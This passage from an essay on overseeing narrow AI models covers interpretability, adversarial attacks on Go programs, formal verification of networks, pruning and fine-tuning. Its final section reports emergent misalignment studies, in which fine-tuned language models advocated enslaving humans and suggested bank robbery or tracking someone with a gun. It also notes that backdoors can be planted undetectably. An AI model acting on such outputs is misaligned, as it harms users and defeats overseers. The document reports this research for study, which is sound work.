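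The genome model Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers linked one feature to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside the genomes of bacteria. *LAMBDA*, an outside benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. In some it was active in the right places, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. A detector based on the feature scored 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The prophage label was useful, but an overseer who relied on it for an unfamiliar genome could easily have been misled.

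Researchers have extended this work to models that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) studies the part of ESMFold that turns information about a sequence into a structure, and checks whether features that seem to represent structure only respond to which amino acid is present. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model similar to AlphaFold, and points out that neither its inputs nor its outputs mean much to a person who simply looks at them. Anyone can read the sentences that activate a language model's feature, but it takes a biologist to see what a set of protein fragments has in common. The paper's method reduces the number of features evaluated for each interpretable one by a factor of about 4.4, but it finds only just over half of the interpretable features.

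Fine-tuning a protein model for a single measurement does not remove this problem. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied a model trained to predict the temperature at which small antibodies lose their shape. Some features corresponded to known causes of stability, and others pointed to parts of the protein that nobody had linked to stability. Interpreting the features still took a lot of manual work by experts.

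### Race in medical scans

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and the networks performed very well. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1.

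| What the model received | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | About 0.65 |

The obvious explanations therefore accounted for little of the result. Gichoya and colleagues then removed information about bone density from the images, and the networks still worked. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one-ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. They even worked on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer make out any anatomy. The researchers could not identify any specific cue in the images that explained the results.

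These networks had one task and one narrow output, and the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for, but they still couldn't find it. This may be partly because the information seemed to be spread over the whole image rather than contained in a single cue.

Later studies suggest explanations for this result. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work that predicted race from only the number of pixels at each shade of grey, and other work that found a large effect from patient positioning. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and concluded that such predictions depend largely on cues unrelated to biology. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound, and seemed to do so through known differences between patient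 groups. These explanations are plausible but don't fully account for the X-ray results, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks also worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race in a diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that networks trained to detect a single disease contained about as much racial information as a network trained on ordinary photographs. This suggests that the disease networks made little use of that information. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found that a chest X-ray model meant for many uses separated racial groups more clearly than one trained on a single dataset, which is some evidence in favour of narrower training.

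But narrow training doesn't remove information about race altogether. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* took networks that had learned only to estimate breast density and trained them further to predict race. These networks had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a network trained to predict race from the start. Some of this ability may have come from the further training.

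The most practical evidence of harm came from error rates. Gichoya and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than other patients. Researchers only had to split the errors by group, as Relins and Birks recommend for narrow models, and did not need to know which features of the image the network used.

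### Go programs that lose to weak play

Error rates can also miss serious failures. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed that an opponent trained to exploit it could win with simple and unusual play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this opponent won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move. Most of the attacks involve a ring-shaped group of stones that the program fails to protect. Human experts can copy the attack, and even novices can learn to defend against it.

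Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won up to 92% of games. This took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version rarely lost to the attackers it had met in training. A new variant beat it 90% of the time, with 26% of its training compute.
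- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the original design was at fault. The new program also lost to ring-shaped attacks.

The defences had some effect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that an attacker needed more computing power to gain each additional win against a defended version, and the researchers think much more training of this kind might make attacks impractical. But when KataGo's May 2024 version examined 65,536 positions per move, a new attacker still won 56% of games.

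Go should have been a favourable case. Tseng and colleagues point out that the program is far better than people on average, an opponent has a limited set of moves each turn, and the developers knew what the weakness looked like. A narrow task limits an attacker's options on each move, but Go still has far more possible positions than training can cover. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness arises because a program trained against copies of itself rarely encounters such positions. Nobody has confirmed this by finding the fault inside the network.

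A similar gap appears in chess when the starting position changes. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network rated 2750 in standard chess that falls close to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. The pieces move in almost the same way, so a user might assume the network's skill would carry over.

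### Clear scores and missing reasons

Relins and Birks pointed out that a fixed task has definite right answers. For a protein's structure, a laboratory may need months to find them. These answers also help researchers who look inside the network test whether a feature represents a fork in chess or a binding site in a protein. There is often no agreed way to check whether a feature labelled "sarcasm" really represents sarcasm.

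However, an overseer can't ask a specialist network why it made a choice. A language model can write out its reasoning for a monitor to read, though what it writes doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. AlphaZero can only show the moves it expects, and a race classifier produces only a score. When a specialist is better than its supervisors, they also can't easily check its answers by redoing the work. They have to wait for the outcome or trust its past record, and the Go results show that a good record can hide a weakness.

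Researchers are trying to find the missing reasons inside the networks. Goodfire's *evee explaining genetic variants* describes a tool that predicts whether a DNA change causes disease and explains each prediction by identifying the biological features in Evo 2 that the change disrupts. This could give a geneticist a specific claim to check, such as damage to a known binding site. The tool will work best where the features already have reliable names, but reliability can vary between genomes, as it did for the prophage feature.

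## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Narrow models have a clearer advantage in mathematical proof than in interpretability. Researchers can now prove or disprove safety properties of small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, but they have no comparable proofs for large language models. This advantage depends on a network having few inputs and on someone being able to specify exactly what it must do, and many narrow models meet neither condition.

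Proof can rule out behaviour that testing would miss. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Formal verification of a network usually means proving that every input in a chosen set gives an output in an acceptable set. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues guarantee only a minimum accuracy, so they allow some wrong outputs.

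### Ranges and cases

Most networks in this field use the same kind of neuron as the two-switch network. Researchers write its function, max(0, *x*), as ReLU(*x*), so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Here is a small network with one input, *x*, which can be anything between 0 and 1:

- *y* = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *x*)

The task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.5. Trying values one by one can't prove this, because there are infinitely many.

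Bound propagation sends a range through the network instead of a single number. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, and so is 0.5 − *x*. ReLU turns the negative part of each range into zero, so each neuron's output is between 0 and 0.5, and the sum is between 0 and 1. This bound is correct but too weak, because the sum never exceeds 0.5. The first neuron reaches 0.5 only when *x* is 1, and the second only when *x* is 0, but bound propagation computes each range separately and doesn't account for both neurons having the same input.

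Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x* is at most 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 0.5, so *y* is at most 0.5. If *x* is at least 0.5, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 0.5, so *y* is again at most 0.5. The two cases cover every possible input, which completes the proof.

Splitting can produce too many cases to check. Suppose a network has *n* inputs, each with its own pair of neurons like the pair above, and adds up the *n* results. The total never exceeds *n*/2, but proving this with ranges requires splitting every input at 0.5. Each split doubles the number of cases, so there are 2^*n* cases, which is 1,024 for 10 inputs and about 2 × 10^90 for 300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same doubling can happen in any network of this type, because each neuron either passes on its total or outputs zero. Once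 it is known which of the two each neuron does, only linear equations remain, and these are easy to check, but *m* neurons allow up to 2^*m* combinations.

Better bounds can make many of the splits unnecessary. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is at most *x*/2, and ReLU(0.5 − *x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels *x* and leaves 0.5, which proves the property without splitting into cases. The best current solvers (programs that search for a proof or a counterexample) use straight-line bounds like these, and split only where the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

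### Why some proofs are out of reach

Straight lines fit this example exactly, but no known method avoids the explosion of cases on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a given property is NP-complete. A method that was always fast would therefore also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

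The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has a number of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, and each condition says that at least one of three statements is true. Write *p*, *q* and *r* for the three statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single neuron is then enough to check a condition:

- result = 1 − ReLU(1 − *p* − *q* − *r*)

The result is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the conditions. If there are 50 conditions, the puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum can reach 50.

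The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1. The pair of neurons from the earlier example can enforce this, because *y* reaches 0.5 only when *x* is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues printed a different pair, which would also allow an input of 0.5. Sälzer and Lange published a corrected proof of the theorem in 2021.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. But a narrow task doesn't guarantee an easy proof, since the networks in the argument perform a single task and output little more than one number. Small size helps more directly, because a network with fewer neurons has fewer combinations to rule out.

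### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, and tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Engineers had first built the system around a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. They then trained 45 networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, that could replace the table.

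Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The one with the lowest score is chosen. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out faults in the untested cases between them.

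Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. During the search, it lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs them. It splits on a neuron only after five repairs. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the behaviour of all the others.

For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. For 41, they proved that "clear of conflict" always gets a good enough score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This second proof took about 110 hours of computing, and the solver ran out of time on the other four networks. The solver also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, a fault that the researchers said retraining would address.

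Solvers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three solvers settled all 186 of the standard questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Earlier attempts took days on some of these questions and never finished on others. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

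### What solvers can settle now

Thirteen solvers took part in the 2026 competition, each on one rented cloud machine. The main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That percentage says little about networks in general, because the people who proposed the questions chose how hard to make them, and almost a third concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters. The results for particular kinds of network are more informative:

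| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Artificial functions of two numbers | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | About 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Classifier of small photos (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
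| Small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifier | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16, a classifier of large photos | 138 million | 150,528 | About 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty here too. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Part of the reason is that the transformer set excludes questions that a simple method could prove, while some of the VGG-16 questions allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers are also harder because their attention heads multiply values together, and straight lines fit such products less well than they fit ReLU. Another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result is hard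 to trust because most questions with a known counterexample had been filtered out, so a solver that always answered "proved" might also have scored 200.

Having few inputs seems to make a network easier to verify than having few parameters does. With two inputs, a solver can divide the input area into small squares and check each one, which works even for a network with tens of millions of parameters. Dividing each input into 100 slices gives 10,000 pieces for two inputs, 10 billion for five, and far too many to check for an image. Narrow tasks in control engineering often have only a handful of inputs. A network that reads X-rays is just as narrow, but its input has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so in this respect it is no easier to verify than a general-purpose image model.

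Proofs about the few-input networks also give much stronger guarantees. A proof about ACAS Xu covers a whole region of possible encounters, while each proof about VGG-16 covers slightly altered versions of one photograph. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that small input changes have little effect anywhere in a network's input range, but succeeded only for small networks.

A network that is easy to check isn't necessarily safe. Solvers settled 36 questions about traffic-sign classifiers, all by finding a counterexample rather than proving the property.

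### Training networks for proof

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but the network becomes less accurate. One of the competition's benchmarks includes four networks trained this way to sort small photos into ten classes. The table shows how often each network is right, and how often a solver could also prove that no small change to the photo alters the answer. A small change means that each colour value changes by at most 2 or 8 steps out of 255.

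| Allowed change | Network | Right | Provably right | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary networks get well over 90% of these photos right. An operator who wants a guarantee against changes of 8 steps would have to accept a classifier that gets more than 40% of the photos wrong.

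Size makes proofs harder, but not consistently, even when networks share the same basic design and task. For changes of 2 steps, widening the standard network more than doubled the share of questions that the solver couldn't settle, but for changes of 8 steps it made no difference.

### When the solver is wrong

Solvers are themselves complicated programs, and Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the 13 gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished solver had 955 such answers, mostly because of a late bug, and the winner had one. The organisers would eventually like solvers to produce proofs of safety that another program can check. Until then, "proved" usually means that a solver with a good record reported that the property has no counterexample.

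### Properties without a formula

A proof that a car's camera network detects every pedestrian would have to cover every grid of pixels that shows a pedestrian. Nobody has a formula for that set, and if someone did, the car could use the formula instead of the network. The task and its output are already narrow, but that does not help, and neither would a smaller network, because the formula has to describe how pedestrians appear in images, whatever network is used.

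Researchers usually prove robustness. They take one image with a known answer and show that the network's answer stays the same for every image that differs from it only slightly. A proof about one photograph of a pedestrian therefore doesn't cover a photograph of a different pedestrian. The permitted differences can also be tiny. In one competition benchmark, networks recognise objects in a room while the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Solvers proved robustness in 93 of 100 cases.

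Another benchmark shows how much a formula can miss when applied to language. It uses messages to chatbots, including questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the message from 30 of them. To represent rewordings of each message, the designers generated variations of it and took the smallest 30-dimensional box containing them all.

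α,β-CROWN settled every question about these boxes, and found that the property fails in 662 of 1,080 cases. However, a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. A counterexample may therefore be a message that no user could send. The proof also covers only the small classifier, so it doesn't establish that the language model gives similar numbers to messages with similar meanings.

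Some researchers use a second network to describe the inputs. In one benchmark, a generator turns five numbers, including the distance to a car ahead, into a camera image, and another network estimates the distance from that image. The solver treats the two as one network with five inputs. This makes "every image of a car 20 metres away" precise enough for a proof. The leading solvers settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 questions. But the proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not include those a real camera would take in fog.

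Even the engineers of ACAS Xu had trouble stating what they wanted. One property said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver got an answer for 36 networks, and the property failed for 35 of them. The failures were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. That judgement may well be right, but people had to make it, because the solver could only show that the property was false.

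Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a similar distinction in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They accept that formal methods can verify networks with few inputs, but say that the larger networks in systems such as self-driving cars are too complex and lack formal specifications. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialised systems partly because a precise specification lets developers catch errors before anyone uses the system, but they concede that this fails for single tasks such as translation.

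A narrow task helps when people can state the right answer in terms of the network's own inputs and outputs. Another benchmark uses networks that choose settings for a power grid. Engineers already have equations for how much power a line can carry and how flows must balance, so they can require the settings to satisfy these equations to within a small tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled whether the networks met this requirement in 68 of 69 cases. Restricting a general-purpose model to "yes" or "no" makes its possible outputs easy to list, but someone still has to specify the inputs for which "yes" is correct.

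### The system around the network

A proof that a network gives the intended advice doesn't show that an aircraft will avoid a collision. That also depends on the sensors, how quickly the aircraft turns, and what the other aircraft does. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice avoids collisions, and suggested combining their method with earlier work on which manoeuvres are safe.

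For simple machines, researchers can include the physics in the proof. In one competition benchmark, solvers must determine whether a network steering a small drone always returns it to a stable position when it starts within a given region. Two solvers settled all 80 questions, and no other solver settled more than nine. To make the proofs feasible, the designers replaced the equations for the drone's motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to an approximation of the drone's motion, and someone still has to measure how far it differs from the real motion.

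Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove something about a simpler program that can override it. Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses a basic sensor such as radar and a formula for stopping distance. Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance of such a system is feasible in a tightly limited setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. The guarantee doesn't depend on how large the driving network is or what its training covered.

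Such guards can cause accidents themselves, as when a brake engages without need and the car is hit from behind. A guard that has to recognise pedestrians also needs its own trained network, which then has to be verified too. A narrow purpose helps because engineers can list what might go wrong and design a guard for each hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developers of a general-purpose model can't make such a list, since they don't know where people will use the model.

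Engineers of a narrow system can still overlook hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), cites a safety analysis of a face recognition system in criminal justice and of a system that monitors drug prescriptions. In both, the analysts found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and organisations used the systems. Proofs about either network would probably have missed them.

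### The network that actually runs

A solver usually analyses a network using exact numbers, but computers round. A calculator that keeps only three digits rounds 1,000 + 1 to 1,000, so it gives 0 for 1,000 + 1 − 1,000. If it does the subtraction first, it gives 1. The order in which a computer adds a neuron's inputs can depend on the processor, the software, and how many requests it handles at once.

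Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a solver's result can be correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic but wrong for the same network when deployed. They also built networks that behave well under some deployment conditions and badly under others. Every solver they tested missed the bad behaviour in at least some of these networks. They designed the networks to fool solvers, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks often fail this way. It matters most to a buyer who receives a network and its proof from a supplier they don't trust.

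This problem is easier to deal with when the network is small. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation can cover the network as it actually runs if the machine is predictable and the analysis follows its exact order of operations, precision and rounding. The ACAS Xu networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could run on a dedicated processor that never changes. This would be much harder for a company that runs a large model in several data centres and often changes its hardware and software.

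A user may also want to confirm that the running network is the one somebody checked, and that the supplier has not changed it since. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could help by letting an operator prove that a computation followed a stated procedure, or that training used only permitted data, without revealing the data or the model. These methods work for large models in principle, but they show only where an output came from, not whether it is correct.

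### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which would extend proof from a network's outputs to their effects on the world. It has three parts:

- a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world;
- a specification of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier that produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, for the AI system within that model.

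Dickson responded in the same year that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be only as good as the model and measurements behind it. Dickson thought neither would be good enough in the near future for something as complicated as human biology. Bloomfield and Rushby also call such proposals speculative. They think such a guarantee requires a thorough understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for trained networks.

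Dickson's objection is convincing for a general-purpose model, whose answers could affect almost anything. A proof that no answer will help anyone make a dangerous virus would need a model of biology and of what readers already know, and better solvers wouldn't remove that need. The objection is weaker for a narrow controller, because the relevant part of the world may be a few distances and speeds that obey well-known equations. The drone benchmark already has the structure that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, on a very small scale.

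This makes guaranteed safe AI one of the better arguments for narrow systems, but it applies to fewer of them than advocates of narrow AI usually have in mind, because the system has to act on something that people can both model and measure. A drone in an empty room meets that condition, but a model that screens job applicants doesn't, even though it may have fewer parameters than the drone's navigation software.

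### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs about ordinary programs are much further along than proofs about neural networks. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names CompCert as one of the first major successes. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, and its developers proved that a realistic compiler could be correct. Such projects used to take experts years, but language models such as Claude can now write proofs of this kind.

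When an AI such as Claude proves that a program is correct, the proof is about the program and establishes nothing about the AI. Even if the program runs a neural network, the proof may establish nothing about that network's behaviour. For example, the software that runs ACAS Xu multiplies the inputs by grids of weights and adds up the results. Someone could prove that it does this arithmetic correctly and never reads the wrong part of memory, but the proof would still hold if the weights were random. Showing that the system's advice is sensible requires reasoning about the weights themselves, as Katz and colleagues did.

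It is also easier to prove things about programs than about neural networks. Programmers divide a program into parts that a proof can follow, whereas training gives a network no such parts. Some useful properties, such as never reading the wrong part of memory, also apply to almost every program and need no new specification, but few interesting properties apply to every network.

Software proofs offer a way to use a model that nobody can verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing a proof, because a small program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs, and the model can then try again. People have to trust the checker, which is itself verified, but not the model. The benefit comes from narrow output. The model can be as large and broad as its developers like, as long as people accept only programs with valid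 proofs from it.

People still have to read what the proof claims to show. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics behind one of the company's systems. The work took one to two times as long as writing the original paper and uncovered a real bug. But the definitions the proof relied on contained a mistake, which made one theorem weaker than the claim in the paper. A checker can't catch that kind of mistake, because the proof of the weaker theorem is valid. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people review the statements.

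## Whether a model trained for one task is narrow inside

A model that does a single job for its users may still contain the skills for thousands of others, especially if its developers fine-tuned it from a general-purpose model. Researchers have made some very small networks narrow inside, but there is little evidence that this works for language models. Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that training a model on one task can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects.

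Besides fine-tuning or distilling a general model, developers can make a specialist model in two other ways. They can train one from scratch, starting with random weights and using only examples of the task. They can also prune a general model by removing the parts the task seems not to need and then retraining the rest.

A buyer who knows only that a model is "specialised" can't tell which method the developer used, even though the method greatly affects what the model contains.

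### When a narrow task is too hard to learn alone

Training from scratch looks like the surest way to get a model that knows nothing else. Michaud and colleagues used their parity networks to test whether it always works. In a small version of their task, a string has two control positions followed by four digits. The first control position selects the first two digits, and the second selects the last two. The network must report whether the number of ones among the selected digits is odd. If the digits are 1 0 1 1, the answers are:

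- only the first control on: the digits are 1 0, with a single one, so odd;
- only the second control on: the digits are 1 1, with two ones, so even;
- both controls on: the digits are 1 0 1 1, with three ones, so odd.

A network that can do the two simpler tasks has nearly solved the combined one. The total is odd when exactly one half is odd, and checking for that is the two-switch task.

In the real experiment, four control positions each selected 4 of 64 digits, so the full task was to find the parity of 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the full task and the four simpler ones, and 27 learned the full task, typically within 200 million examples. They also trained 40 networks on the full task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. Parity is unusually hard to learn in one step because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant digits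 still does no better than guessing.

Michaud and colleagues think the successful networks compute the four small parities in the first layer and combine them in the second. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one, even with about the same number of parameters. But the simpler tasks also helped networks with a single hidden layer, which this explanation doesn't cover.

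Narrow training may therefore be unable to teach some narrow skills. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Even the broader training in this experiment consisted only of parity problems. If medicine works in a similar way, a network might have to learn anatomy before it could learn to recognise a rare tumour, but it would not need to learn unrelated subjects such as history.

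### Cutting a general model down

A developer who needs broad training could still remove the unwanted skills afterwards. To prune a network, Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much the average error on the wanted task changes when that neuron is removed. They then removed the neurons with the lowest scores.

They tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, aiming to keep one family and remove the other. Even after they had removed as many neurons as they could without hurting performance on the tasks they wanted to keep, a little further training often brought back some of the unwanted skill. Depending on the random starting weights, the two skills separated cleanly in some networks and shared neurons in others.

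A different kind of training solved this problem. Michaud and colleagues went on training the network on the wanted task, but minimised this quantity:

- error on the wanted task + λ × total size of the neurons' weights

The size of one neuron's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on size. The penalty pushes training to shrink all of a neuron's weights to zero if the wanted task can do without that neuron. Afterwards, Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons than before, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning, so by this test the network had become narrow inside.

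Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with distillation and training from scratch on two more natural tasks. The first was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a network that could read all ten digits generally took less data than the other methods for the same final size, and only pruning consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The second was to predict Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about 1 billion parameters, and retrained it on Python files. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted code better than models they distilled from a larger Llama or trained from scratch. This comparison doesn't count the training of the original Llama, so it applies to developers who already have a general model.

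Another result makes it doubtful that the pruned language model was narrow. Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers, choosing them by relevance in one version and at random in another. After retraining, the two versions predicted Python almost equally well. If the model had kept its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons, random removal should have destroyed much of that knowledge.

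Poor relevance scores may be part of the explanation. To save computation, Michaud and colleagues estimated the scores for the language model instead of removing each component and measuring the effect. When they checked these estimates, the correlation with the true effect was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for channels. They also say better pruning methods might separate skills more successfully.

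Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the pruned Llama only on Python, so its other abilities are unknown. For the final comparison, they chose plain pruning, which was more efficient, over the penalty that had removed the unwanted skill from the parity networks. The pruned model was smaller and good at its task, but it may have kept a fair amount of Llama's other knowledge.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

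Fine-tuning doesn't remove anything from the model, and it can have effects that nobody intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The flaw in the data was confined to code, but the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, including answers that advocated enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. A model trained on secure code did not show it.

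Researchers at OpenAI soon found that training on data other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and each dataset had this effect. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

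The effect also occurs in much smaller models. Turner and colleagues reproduced it in 2025 in models with under a billion parameters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports it in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters after training on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice.

The largest study so far found the effect less reliable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on both insecure and secure code. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. A model with 671 billion parameters wrote that it would "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after fine-tuning on insecure code.

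| Study | Models | Training data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% of answers misaligned on 8 selected questions, 6% on 48 pre-registered ones |
| Vetter and colleagues | 4 open models | Bad medical, legal or security advice | 17% to 35% of answers misaligned |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models | Insecure code | Consistent effect in 2 models |
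| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 models | Reckless medical advice | Effect in all 12 |

Training on insecure code consistently affected only two open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, and the smallest models hardly changed. This is some evidence that small models are safer to specialise. But training on reckless medical advice affected models of every size they tried, and in the study by Vetter and colleagues, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 17% to 28% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the medical advice is close in subject to their questions about harm, so the behaviour doesn't have to generalise as far as it does from code.

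They also found that stopping training earlier is a partial remedy. In the models that insecure code affected, misalignment mostly appeared late, after a model had learned 93% of the coding task on average. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

To know when to stop, a developer has to test the model on subjects outside its task. This weakens one of the main arguments for narrow models, that an auditor has only one task to measure. The choice of outside test matters too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but a standard benchmark of harmful requests gave no strong sign of it. The affected models answer harmless questions in harmful ways, and a test of harmful questions can easily miss that.

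### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to characters that a model learns about from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after training on bad advice, one of which seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions stopped much of the bad behaviour. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model act more like a character who would give such advice, and who would also suggest robbing a bank.

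Vetter and colleagues repeated this analysis on their four models. Strengthening one feature made a model misaligned in 62% of its answers, more than fine-tuning had. But only a fifth of the features they had selected as likely causes could produce misalignment.

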